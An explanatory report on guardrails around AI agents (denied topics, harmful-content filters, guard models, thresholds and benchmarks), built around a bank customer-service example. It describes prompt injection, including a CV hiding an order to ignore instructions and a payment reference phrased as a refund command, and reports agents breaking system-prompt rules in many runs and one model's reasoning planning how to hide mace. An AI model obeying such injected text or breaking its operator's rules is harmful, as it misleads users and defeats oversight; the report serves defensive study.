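# Guardrails for AI agents: topic blocking, harmful-content filters, personal-data redaction and their limits

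## What a guardrail is and where it sits around an agent

In software built on language models, a guardrail is a check outside the main model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or attempted tool calls. The check then lets the material pass, blocks it, masks part of it or flags it for later attention. Companies place guardrails around chatbots and around agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and acting again.

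Some guardrails are simple, such as a filter that compares text with a list of banned words. Others rely on a guard model, a second model used only to classify text or actions. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, a guardrail is a set of controls. Each control specifies a risk to detect, the intervention points at which to scan for it, and the action that follows a detection. Most competing products fit the same description.

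*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules among many AI agents, uses "guardrail" more loosely, for every kind of control. It separates "intrinsic" guardrails, which shape what a model is disposed to do, from "external" ones, which limit what it is able to do. It counts both training and classifiers that read the model's inputs and outputs as intrinsic. One practical advantage of the narrower sense is that it distinguishes controls that fail for different reasons.

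Suppose a bank runs a customer-service agent with three tools, which look up a customer, send an email and issue a refund. The agent may not give investment advice, which is a denied topic, meaning a subject that an operator forbids in one application whether or not it is harmful. A content filter, which is a classifier for fixed categories of harmful material, is meant to stop the agent from producing abuse. The agent must also mask personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person.

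### Training, prompts and permissions

In safety training, the developer adjusts the model itself, before the bank ever sees it, so that it tends to refuse dangerous or abusive requests. A guardrail leaves the model unchanged. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, which the company describes as separate AI systems, to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Training also leaves a gap for the bank, because the developer has no particular reason to train a general-purpose model to avoid investment advice, since most of its users may want some.

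The bank could put its ban in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. This takes almost no work and often succeeds, but enforcement then depends entirely on the model following the rule. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran agents on simulated airline, in-car assistant and medical-record tasks with the full rules in the system prompt. A program recorded, but did not block, every tool call that broke a rule it could check. Between 20% and 78% of task runs contained at least one violation.

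The rates differ because the models and tasks differed. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o broke a rule in 52% of runs and the newer GPT-5 in 20%. The 78% came from medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate GPT-5 and the agent had only generic tools for composing its own web requests. The count is also a little strict, because on the airline and medical tasks it includes runs in which the agent could not supply a detail that the check needed, such as the customer's ID. Models have improved since GPT-5, and the airline figures suggest that the rate falls as they do. But a bank would be unlikely to accept a refund rule that fails in even 5% of runs.

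A permission, by contrast, limits what the agent's account can do, whatever anyone writes. If the bank gives the agent no access to mortgage records, no message can make it retrieve one. But a permission to send email allows abusive emails as well as courteous ones, because it does not depend on the wording. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) treats content guardrails and control over execution as complementary layers. In practice, the line between them is blurred. Hong and colleagues use the term "symbolic guardrails" for fixed checks in program code, which other engineers would call access control or a policy engine (software that allows or refuses tool calls by fixed rules).

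### One turn of a chatbot

Suppose first that the bank's system has no tools and can only talk, and a customer asks it whether to move her savings into technology shares. Suppose also that the system runs on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives companies access to language models. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the guardrail checks her message against all the bank's configured policies in parallel to save time. If the message violates any policy, the customer receives a reply that the bank wrote in advance, the system discards any answer from the model, and AWS charges for the check but not for the model.

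If the message passes, the model writes a response and the guardrail checks it too. The guardrail then replaces the response with the prepared message, masks the sensitive parts, or returns the response unchanged.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes nearly the same sequence for a rival product, which can also clean a prompt before sending it to the model. Google Cloud advises customers to configure the prompt and response checks separately. The main concerns for prompts are attacks and users who paste in sensitive data. For responses, they are leaks, harmful or off-brand text, and malicious links.

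This system handles only text. A bad answer can do real damage if the customer acts on it, but the second check examines the answer before she can read it.

### One loop of an agent

Now the system has its tools back. A customer writes that the bank charged him a card fee twice. He asks for a refund and an email confirming it.

1. His message, the user input, reaches the model together with the system prompt and a description of the available tools.
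2. The model produces either text for the customer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. In this case it asks for the customer lookup, with his account number.
3. The bank's software, and not the model, runs the lookup.
4. The record comes back as the tool result. The software appends it to the material the model has already received, and the model works from all of it in the next round.
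5. The cycle repeats with a call to the refund tool and then a call to the email tool.
6. The model writes its final output, a note telling the customer that his money is on the way.

An agent's trajectory is its sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Microsoft defines four intervention points along it: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points are still in preview. Products differ in how much of the trajectory their filters check.

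The agent affects the outside world at step 3, each time the software executes a call. A lookup changes nothing, but a refund moves money and an email cannot be unsent. A check on the final output runs after the refund and the email have gone out, and the text it inspects is a harmless confirmation.

A check on the user's message can also fail because it finishes too late. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, explains that input guardrails start at the same time as the agent by default. This reduces the delay, but the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail trips. A developer can switch to a blocking mode, in which the agent waits for the check to finish. For tools with side effects, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends placing the validation next to the tool, which for the bank means a check on the refund call.

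The loop also gives hostile text a second way to reach the model. In a chatbot without documents or tools, the user is the only outsider whose words reach the model. In an agent, every tool result may contain someone else's words, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text, often inside a document or web page, written to make a model follow instructions its user did not give. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV that orders the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. In the bank example, a payment reference could be written as an order to refund £500, and the customer lookup would return it to the model with the rest of the data.

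Databases once had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Engineers largely fixed it by making the database treat such input strictly as data. David C argues that the same fix cannot work for language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Filters that look for known attack phrases do not solve the problem either, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. David C concludes that designers should assume the model is "inherently confusable" and put fixed limits on what it can do.

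### Responses to a detection

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three responses. The guardrail can block the content and substitute a prepared message. It can replace the detected text with a placeholder such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, but only for sensitive information. Or it can detect the content, recording the finding without changing anything. The detect setting lets the bank test a new filter on real traffic without disrupting users, and Google Cloud recommends starting in the equivalent mode. Microsoft offers flagging without blocking for models but, so far, not for agents.

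Blocking inside an agent's loop can take more than one form. OpenAI's tool guardrails let a developer stop the entire run, or skip a single tool call and return a short message to the model so that it can try something else. With Anthropic's Fable 5, when the classifiers detect a request in a restricted area, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

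The remaining response is to ask a person. In OpenAI's version, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run pauses before anything executes and returns the pending call with a saved copy of the run's state. Someone approves or rejects the call, perhaps hours later, and the run continues from where it stopped. The bank could require approval for refunds but not for lookups.

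Some services only return a finding and leave the customer's own software to act on it. AWS introduced one for agents, the InvokeGuardrailChecks interface, in June 2026. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, it does not block, pass or redact anything. It would therefore protect nobody until the bank's programmers wrote code to act on its findings.

### What a typical product contains

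Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is a fair specimen of what the large cloud companies sell. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* names six safeguards:

- Content filters cover hate, insults, sexual material, violence and misconduct. A further category covers prompt attacks, which include prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules).
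- Denied topics are subjects that the operator defines for its own application. AWS's example happens to be a bank that wants to keep out illegal investment advice.
- Word filters block exact words or phrases, such as profanity or the names of competitors.
- Sensitive information filters detect items such as addresses, dates of birth and US social security numbers, and then block or mask them. The operator can add patterns of its own, for instance the format of an account number.
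- Contextual grounding checks detect answers that the source document does not support, or that do not address the question.
- Automated Reasoning checks test answers against logical rules, for example that a chatbot recommends only products in stock.

The last two are for accuracy, a separate subject that the rest of this report does not cover. To enforce its three rules, the bank would switch on denied topics, content filters and sensitive information filters. It would also need to keep testing them, because AWS automatically updates the models behind the safeguards, which can change how a filter behaves even if the bank changes nothing.

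### Counting the errors

A guardrail can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is an acceptable item that it flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. Guard models usually give each item a score, and the threshold is the score above which the guardrail acts. Suppose that 1,000 messages reach the bank's agent in a day and that 50 of them ask for investment advice. These invented counts show one filter at two thresholds:

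| Threshold | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Acceptable messages flagged | Acceptable messages passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 3 | 95 | 855 |

Recall is the share of true violations that the guardrail catches, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%, at the higher threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the guardrail wrongly flags, here 20 out of 950, or about 2%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number by dividing twice their product by their sum, which gives 0.73.

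At the lower threshold, recall rises to 94%, but precision drops to 33%, the false positive rate reaches 10% and F1 falls to 0.49. Whether this makes the filter worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a bank's lawyers may care far more about catching seven more violations than about giving 75 more customers an unhelpful reply.

Precision also depends on how rare violations are. If only 5 of the 1,000 messages asked for investment advice, the filter at 0.8 would catch 4 of them and, at the same false positive rate, wrongly flag about 21 others. Its precision would fall to 16%.

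Products seldom show customers the raw score. They offer settings such as low, medium and high, whose meanings differ between suppliers. On Bedrock, "high" is the strictest filter strength, and AWS notes that it blocks content even when the filter's confidence is low. In Google Cloud's Model Armor, "high" is the most lenient setting and flags only near-certain violations.

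## Denied topics

Denied topics are subjects that an operator does not allow its agent to discuss, and they vary by business. A bank may forbid its agent to give investment advice, while a stockbroker may build an agent to give it.

A denied topic need not be harmful, so a filter for harmful content can miss it almost entirely. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares guard models on DynaBench, a set of 543 test examples in which each conversation comes with rules of the kind an operator might write. One of the models, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, has fixed categories of harm. It still applied those categories when given the custom rules, and caught only 6 of the 267 violations.

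A banned word list is cruder than a denied topic. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* gives a limit of 10,000 custom entries, each of at most three words. Exact matching works well for a competitor's name but poorly for a subject. If the bank listed "shares", the filter would block a customer who writes that his wife shares his account, but it would pass one who asks where to put £20,000 for a better return.

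An operator can instead list the subjects that the agent may discuss and block everything else. The two approaches differ when a customer raises a subject that nobody planned for. If he asks the bank's agent about a rash on his arm, a list of denied topics lets the question through unless it includes medicine. An allowed list of accounts, cards and payments blocks the question, but it may also block a customer who asks when the branch opens, so the bank has to keep adding harmless subjects.

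### Building a denied topic on Bedrock

AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* asks the operator for three things:

- **Name:** a noun or short phrase, such as "Investment Advice", with no description in it.
- **Definition:** a summary of the subject and its subtopics.
- **Sample phrases:** up to five optional examples of text to filter out, each of up to 100 characters. One of AWS's own is "Should I invest in gold?"

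A guardrail can hold up to 30 denied topics. For each one, the bank decides separately for prompts and responses whether to run the check, and whether to block the text or only record the detection.

The bank's definition of a denied topic can be up to 200 characters long in the service's Classic tier and 1,000 in its Standard tier, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. Classic covers English, French and Spanish. Standard, which AWS launched in June 2025, covers up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). To use Standard, the bank must accept cross-Region inference, which means AWS may process the text in another region. The bank chooses a profile that sets the possible regions, and it would need to check them if it has to keep customers' data in one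 country.

AWS warns against several ways of defining a denied topic, including negative definitions such as "everything except medical information", which would in effect turn the denied topic into an allowed list. AWS does not give a reason, but a likely one is that the filter compares a message with a described subject, and "everything except medical information" hardly describes one. Taken literally, that definition would also cover ordinary greetings.

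Definitions written as instructions have a similar fault. AWS advises against "Block all contents associated to cryptocurrency". The bank has already chosen to block the topic in a separate setting, so the instruction to block adds nothing, and the rest barely describes the subject. AWS prefers a definition that names the activities of investing in, selling, transacting in or procuring cryptocurrencies.

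AWS also tells operators not to use a denied topic to catch names, because the filter classifies a passage by its subject in context and is not suited to finding every mention of a person or competitor. AWS recommends the word filter and the sensitive information filter for that.

### Five requests to the bank

AWS's sample definition of investment advice covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations" about managing or allocating funds or assets with the aim of "generating returns or achieving specific financial objectives". At just under 200 characters, it fits within either tier's length limit. The table shows how five invented messages would be classified under a literal reading of the definition. A real filter might classify them differently, and the bank would have to run the messages through it to find out.

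| Message | Would the bank want to allow it? | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the difference between a share and a bond? | Probably | Unclear |
| Which of your savings accounts pays the most interest? | Yes | Yes |
| Please stop emailing me about your investment funds. | Yes | No, although it mentions the subject |
| Which of those two would you pick? (The agent has just described two funds.) | No | Only if the filter also sees the earlier messages |
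| You charged me twice for rebalancing my portfolio. Refund one charge, and email me to explain what the other was for. | Yes | The request, probably not; the email, arguably yes |

The savings question is the clearest failure. A customer who asks where her money will earn the most is asking about allocating funds to generate returns, so the bank would refuse to describe its own products. The question about shares and bonds is harder to classify. It is purely factual, but someone might also ask it just before buying one or the other.

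The message "Which of those two would you pick?" contains no financial words, so if the guardrail receives it alone, improving the topic definition won't help.

In the last case, the agent has to discuss the denied subject to finish a permitted task. Rebalancing means selling some holdings and buying others to restore a chosen mix of investments. An email explaining the charge therefore has to describe how the bank allocated the customer's money to meet her goals, which is close to the wording of the definition. If the filter blocks the original message, she does not get the refund the bank owes her. If it blocks only the explanation, she may get the money and then a notice that the agent cannot discuss investments.

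A narrower definition would fix most of this: "Recommendations to buy, sell or hold shares, bonds, funds or other securities, and requests for such recommendations." It leaves out savings accounts without mentioning them, and it doesn't cover explanations of past charges. But it also leaves out a customer's question about whether to pay off her mortgage or put more into her pension, and the bank's lawyers may well consider answering that to be advice. They would probably prefer to keep the broad rule and write an exception for savings accounts, but AWS's guidance rules that out.

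### Scripted conversations and allowed subjects

An earlier approach was to script parts of the conversation. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes a toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA that stands between the user and the model. Developers write rules for it in Colang, a small formal language for describing sequences of events, including conversations. For the bank, a rule on investment advice might work like this:

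1. A customer asks whether gold is a good place for his savings.
2. A language model condenses the message into a canonical form, which is a short standard phrase such as "ask for investment advice". The toolkit selects some of the developer's own canonical forms and shows them to the model as examples.
3. The software finds a dialogue flow that starts with this form. The flow leads to a canonical form for the reply, such as "decline and offer an appointment".
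4. The customer receives a reply of that kind.

Older chatbots sorted messages into a closed set of intents. In *NeMo Guardrails*, the model generates the canonical form, so it can produce one that the developer never listed. The software can also apply rules that a language model generates. The developer can control what happens after a detection, including in later turns of the conversation, whereas a denied topic on Bedrock only returns a fixed message. But someone has to think through the conversations in advance and write the flows.

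The toolkit is in active development, and flows in both versions of Colang still work, but NVIDIA's *Release Notes* show it moving towards plain checks on inputs and outputs. Version 0.21 introduced an optional engine, IORails, which runs checks for harmful content, off-topic messages and jailbreaks in parallel. By version 0.24, IORails could run every built-in check that does not depend on Colang context variables.

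NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control* describes a guard model that works with the toolkit and makes an allowed list possible. The model takes an instruction naming the allowed and disallowed subjects, and the conversation up to the user's latest message, and classifies that message as on-topic or off-topic. In NVIDIA's example, the instruction forbids talk of travel and tourist destinations, and the model marks a question about the most popular beach in Barcelona as off-topic. Because the model also receives the earlier turns, it at least has the information to judge a question that depends on them, such as "Which of those two would you pick?"

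The topic check examines only what the user writes, so NVIDIA's tutorial sets up no topic check on responses. If a customer asks a permitted question about her balance and the agent also suggests buying bonds, the check will not detect the suggestion.

### Policies that a model reads at run time

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples rather than from the written policy, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a written policy and a piece of text as input and determine whether the text breaks the policy. An operator can therefore change the policy by editing it. OpenAI published the weights, so operators can also run the models on their own machines.

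According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the policy goes into the system message and the text to be judged goes in as the user's message. OpenAI recommends that a policy have four parts. The bank's might contain the following:

- **Instruction:** return 1 if the text breaks the policy and 0 if it does not.
- **Definitions:** what counts as an investment and what counts as a recommendation.
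- **Criteria:** advice on securities or pensions breaks the policy, while facts about the bank's own savings accounts do not.
- **Examples:** four to six short messages close to the line, each with its correct label.

AWS tells operators to leave much of this out of a definition. The exception for savings accounts can be included as a plain sentence. OpenAI also advises stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and avoiding words such as "usually". It suggests 400 to 600 tokens as the best length for a policy, although the models can give reasonable results with about 10,000.

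The model first reasons about the policy in a separate channel, then gives its verdict. The operator can ask for just a 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a short rationale that a compliance officer could read later. The bank's own software then has to act on the verdict.

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller model, running on four of NVIDIA's A100 data-centre chips, took an average of 8 seconds per example at its low reasoning setting, 22 at medium and 63 at high. The slower settings did not make it more accurate. On the researchers' own test of custom policies, F1 was 86.7% at low, 86.6% at medium and 77.7% at high, and the high setting also scored worse than the low one on all five other benchmarks. Even eight seconds would be a long wait in a live chat, especially if the guardrail checks both the question and the answer.

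OpenAI selectively uses an internal relative of these models, called Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner should examine. Sometimes the check runs in the background while the user is already reading. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than a policy-reading model. A policy-reading model makes most sense for an operator like the bank, which has its own rule and few labelled messages.

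Accuracy drops when one prompt contains several policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often models labeled a text correctly under every policy supplied. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much bigger general model.

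These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. OpenAI does not state how many policies it supplied, but with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. Combining policies also causes some real loss, which OpenAI describes as "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" with each added policy. The bank would do better to check its most important topics one at a time, if it can afford the extra calls.

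### Exceptions and dependent rules

Exceptions are useful only if the model applies them correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 invented conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty.

At level L0, every rule stands alone. Some rules cover behaviour that clearly appears in the conversation, while others are distractors on the same subject that never apply. Level L1 adds exceptions and conditions. In one privacy example, a chatbot breaks a rule by giving guidance on using a named person's social media posts without adding that this is not legal advice. An exception for urgent deadlines waives that rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers have cleared the work. A condition, by contrast, can make otherwise acceptable behaviour a violation. At level L2, the researchers rewrote the policies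 in an entirely fictional vocabulary so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about safety rules.

The guard has to list every rule broken in a conversation, on average between five and seven. The main score, the rule matching rate, gives some credit for near misses by marking each answer as a match or a failure at four levels of strictness (70%, 80%, 90% and 100%) and averaging the results. At 80%, for instance, missed rules and wrongly listed rules may each equal at most 20% of the number actually broken.

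Suppose a conversation breaks six rules and the guard finds five of them, with no false positives. One miss is acceptable at the 70% and 80% levels, which allow 1.8 and 1.2 errors. It is too many at the 90% level, which allows 0.6, and at the 100% level, which allows none. The answer matches at two of the four levels, so it scores 50%.

| Level | Average rules in a policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
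|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: independent rules | 16 | 56.8% | 65.3% | 70.7% |
| L1: exceptions and conditions | 29 | 12.1% | 64.7% | 56.8% |
| L2: fictional vocabulary | 33 | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.9% |

Comparing the columns for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b explains most of its fall. In the one-rule test, the researchers asked about a single rule and gathered the relevant parts of the policy beforehand, and the model did almost as well at L1 as at L0. It can apply an exception placed next to the rule it modifies, but it cannot reliably find the connections among 29 rules and then assemble the full answer. At L2 the same help raises the score only to 27.2%, so the unfamiliar concepts are also difficult in themselves. When the model had to read the whole policy, its scores on the strictest measure, an exact match with the whole set, were 38.6% at L0, 2.0% at L1 and 0.2% at L2.

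Larger general models handle dependent rules better. They also benefit from more reasoning, unlike the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model in Kazemi Rad and colleagues' timings. GPT-5.5 gained 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 at L2 when it moved from low to maximum reasoning effort. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, software that lets a model work through a task in steps, its L1 score on a subset of the test rose from 52.6% to 62.0%.

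Two of the traced errors are relevant to the bank's five requests. At L0, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence negated it. This mistake would wrongly block the customer who wants no more emails about funds. At L1, models tended to rely on one phrase that resembled an exception and ignore the surrounding evidence that the exception did not apply.

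*SafePyramid* tests a harder task than the bank's. An operator with one denied topic needs only a yes or a no, and real policies do not use invented vocabularies. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison. Language models wrote its policies and chose the labels by majority vote, although experts who reviewed a sample agreed with them more than 90% of the time. The drop from L0 to L1 is still a good reason to keep a policy short and to write each exception directly beside its rule.

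### Smaller guards trained on custom rules

A guard model can also learn to apply rules it did not see in training. Two unrelated groups published such models in 2026, both named AdaGuard.

Feng and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology and Fudan University, trained a guardrail model to judge an agent's whole trajectory and list the rules the agent broke. Their training data includes pairs of examples that differ only in the policy and pairs that differ only in the agent's behaviour. A model that used only the policy or only the behaviour would get many of these pairs wrong.

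The largest version of Feng and colleagues' model, with 8 billion parameters, judged 89.5% of examples correctly on their own test set and 76.8% on DynaBench. DynaGuard-8B, from the researchers who built DynaBench, did better on DynaBench, scoring 80.1% there and 64.1% on Feng and colleagues' set. GPT-5.2, which neither group trained for the task, scored 83.1% on DynaBench and 76.1% on Feng and colleagues' set. Violations make up about half of each set, so guessing would score about 50%.

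Each specialised guard did better on its makers' own test, so neither guard's headline figure is a good guide to how well it would enforce a bank's rules. The two tests also measure somewhat different things. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of DynaBench's rules are about style, such as a ban on emojis, and are closer to ordinary instructions than to a safety policy.

Policy length alone did not make the new model fail. When a policy had 51 to 100 rules, the model still identified exactly which rules were broken in 77.2% of cases. This score is far above those on *SafePyramid*, but half of these examples break no rules, while a typical *SafePyramid* conversation breaks several.

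The other AdaGuard comes from the American bank Capital One. It checks a user's message against a list of policies and decides, for each policy, whether the judgment is hard enough to need written reasoning. On Kazemi Rad and colleagues' own test, it reached an F1 of 88.2% in an average of 7.5 seconds, or 86.6% in 2.6 seconds with the reasoning switched off. Gemma-4-26b, an off-the-shelf general model several times its size, scored slightly higher than either, with 88.8% in 3.9 seconds.

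Reasoning helped only a little because it introduced errors as well as fixing them. Near the end of training, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it and made a correct verdict wrong in about 17%. Difficulty mattered much more. When the researchers scored each policy separately, F1 was 90.0% on message-policy pairs they had rated easy and 63.5% on those they had rated hard. They based the ratings on how far three other models agreed about the verdict. They generated the test policies with the same synthetic process as the training data, and they suggest trying policies from real deployments next. For the bank, a plain request for share tips is likely to be an easy case, while the question about savings accounts may well be a hard one.

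## Harmful-content filters

The supplier of a content filter decides in advance what counts as harmful, and the operator mostly chooses how strictly to apply each category. The bank, by contrast, wrote its own rule against investment advice.

The suppliers' lists of harmful content overlap but differ. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines Bedrock's five harm categories. Microsoft's four categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Google Cloud covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and adds a filter for child sexual abuse material that customers cannot turn off. The table shows where six kinds of content would fall on a plain reading of the definitions.

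| Content | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on an ethnic or religious group | Hate | Hate and fairness | Hate speech |
| Insults to one person | Insults | Hate and fairness | Harassment |
| Sexual content | Sexual | Sexual | Sexually explicit |
| Threats of violence against a person | Violence | Violence | Harassment |
| Suicide and self-harm | Not named | Self-harm | Not named, but perhaps dangerous content |
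| Fraud | Misconduct | Not named | Probably dangerous content |

Fraud is a difficult category for a bank because some harmful-content filters may not cover it. Someone might ask the agent to write a fake bank security alert that tricks their grandmother into texting back her PIN. AWS's misconduct category explicitly includes defrauding people. But the message would contain no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so none of Microsoft's four categories clearly applies. The model might well refuse because of its safety training, but an operator on Microsoft's platform can't count on the content filter to catch the request.

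### From text to verdict

The cloud companies publish little about the models behind their filters, but openly available guard models show how such a check can work. An early and influential one was Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. It is a language model that Meta trained to classify conversations instead of continuing them. A check with a model of this type runs roughly as follows:

1. The software assembles a prompt from a taxonomy, which is the list of harm categories and their definitions, and the text to be judged. For a check on a response, it normally includes the user's message too, because "Yes, but double the amount" means nothing without the question.
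2. The guard model calculates how likely each possible next token is. After its training, nearly all the probability goes to "safe" or "unsafe".
3. The probability of "unsafe" becomes the score, which the guardrail compares with its threshold.

Many guard models also name the category of harm. Amazon's filters rate each category separately. In an example from AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, they classify a single statement as hate with high confidence, violence with medium confidence and an insult with low confidence.

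*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained to produce one correct word can succeed by reacting to a few telling phrases and ignoring the rest. The researchers gradually revealed a request for credit card details to several guard models and tracked the scores. The phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving it elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the decision.

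Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, measures which label better explains the text. It uses a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order. The software hides parts of the message and measures how well the model restores them, once on the assumption that the message is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe". If both labels are equally common, a score of 2 means an 88% probability that the text is unsafe. Every hidden word contributes to the score, so one alarming phrase has less influence.

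LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 on benchmarks outside its training data. Its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 0.09, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3Guard. Good calibration makes a threshold easier to choose, because a well-calibrated model should be right about nine times in ten when it gives a score of 0.9. However, LLaDA-Guard needs extra computation because it has to repeat the reconstruction for several samples under both labels.

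### Guard models since 2023

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on the same 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The guards also judged answers from four small models and the reasoning those models wrote beforehand. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for ten of the guards.

| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Final responses | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
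| Llama Guard 1 | 7 | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 70.5 | 63.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 73.1 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 50.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 86.4 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest | 0.6 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, largest | 8 | 88.4 | 83.6 | 75.7 |
| PolyGuard | 8 | 91.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
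| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 |

The older scores are worse than they look because about 57% of the prompts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every prompt would reach an F1 of roughly 73%, the same as Llama Guard 3. The original Llama Guard must have missed more than half of the unsafe prompts. The test is hard for it because the unsafe prompts include ten kinds of attack and the researchers used their own risk categories.

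A filter's size is a poor guide to its quality. The smallest Qwen3Guard beats Llama Guard 4, which has twenty times as many parameters, by about 19 points on both prompts and responses. Newer versions are not always better either, as Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3.

Most of the guards were least accurate when judging written reasoning. In one case, a model's reasoning worked out how to hide mace from airport security, but the model then refused to tell the user. The guards were also very poor at identifying the words that justified a verdict. Even the best scored only 15% for overlap with the annotated evidence, so a human reviewer would still have to read the whole text. The reference labels come from a majority vote of three large language models, with people stepping in only where the models gave no usable evidence. A high F1 therefore means agreement with those models, whose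 labels may be wrong.

### Fast guards and guards that reason

Some guard models write out an argument before they answer. ARBITER, for example, develops the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and compares them. This is a sensible way to treat an ambiguous request, but the model has to generate the whole argument token by token before it can answer.

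*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-Guard, which aims to keep the benefit of ARBITER's written argument without the delay. LR-Guard replaces the argument with 32 special tokens, which it processes together in one pass. Training pushes the model's internal states at those tokens towards ARBITER's states while it reasons. LR-Guard ran 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER on single requests. It can reconstruct a written argument on demand, but only after the verdict, so the text is weak evidence of why the guard decided as it did.

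The gain in speed barely reduced accuracy. On WildGuardMix, a public set of safe and unsafe prompts, ARBITER reached an F1 of 89.1% and LR-Guard 88.9%. But WildGuard, which does no such reasoning, also scored 88.9%. All three were trained on WildGuardMix's training examples. When trained on a different dataset, ToxicChat, ARBITER and LR-Guard both fell to about 74% or slightly below on the same test. This drop of about 15 points is far larger than the 0.2-point gap between ARBITER and WildGuard.

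Reasoning may help more on data unlike a guard's training data. Among guards trained on a third dataset, Aegis 2.0, ARBITER scored 84.2% on WildGuardMix, while AegisGuard, which does not reason, scored 82.1%. In a live chat, a two-point gain would rarely justify the added delay. A reasoning guard might be worth running only on messages that a faster guard can't classify confidently, much as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner.

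### Confidence and severity

The severity of harmful content is separate from a filter's confidence that the content is harmful. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate. A filter can classify it as an insult with near certainty, even though the insult is mild. A customer who writes "I know what time your cashiers go home" may be making a serious threat or a clumsy remark about opening hours. The severity is high if the message is a threat, but the filter's confidence that it is one should be low.

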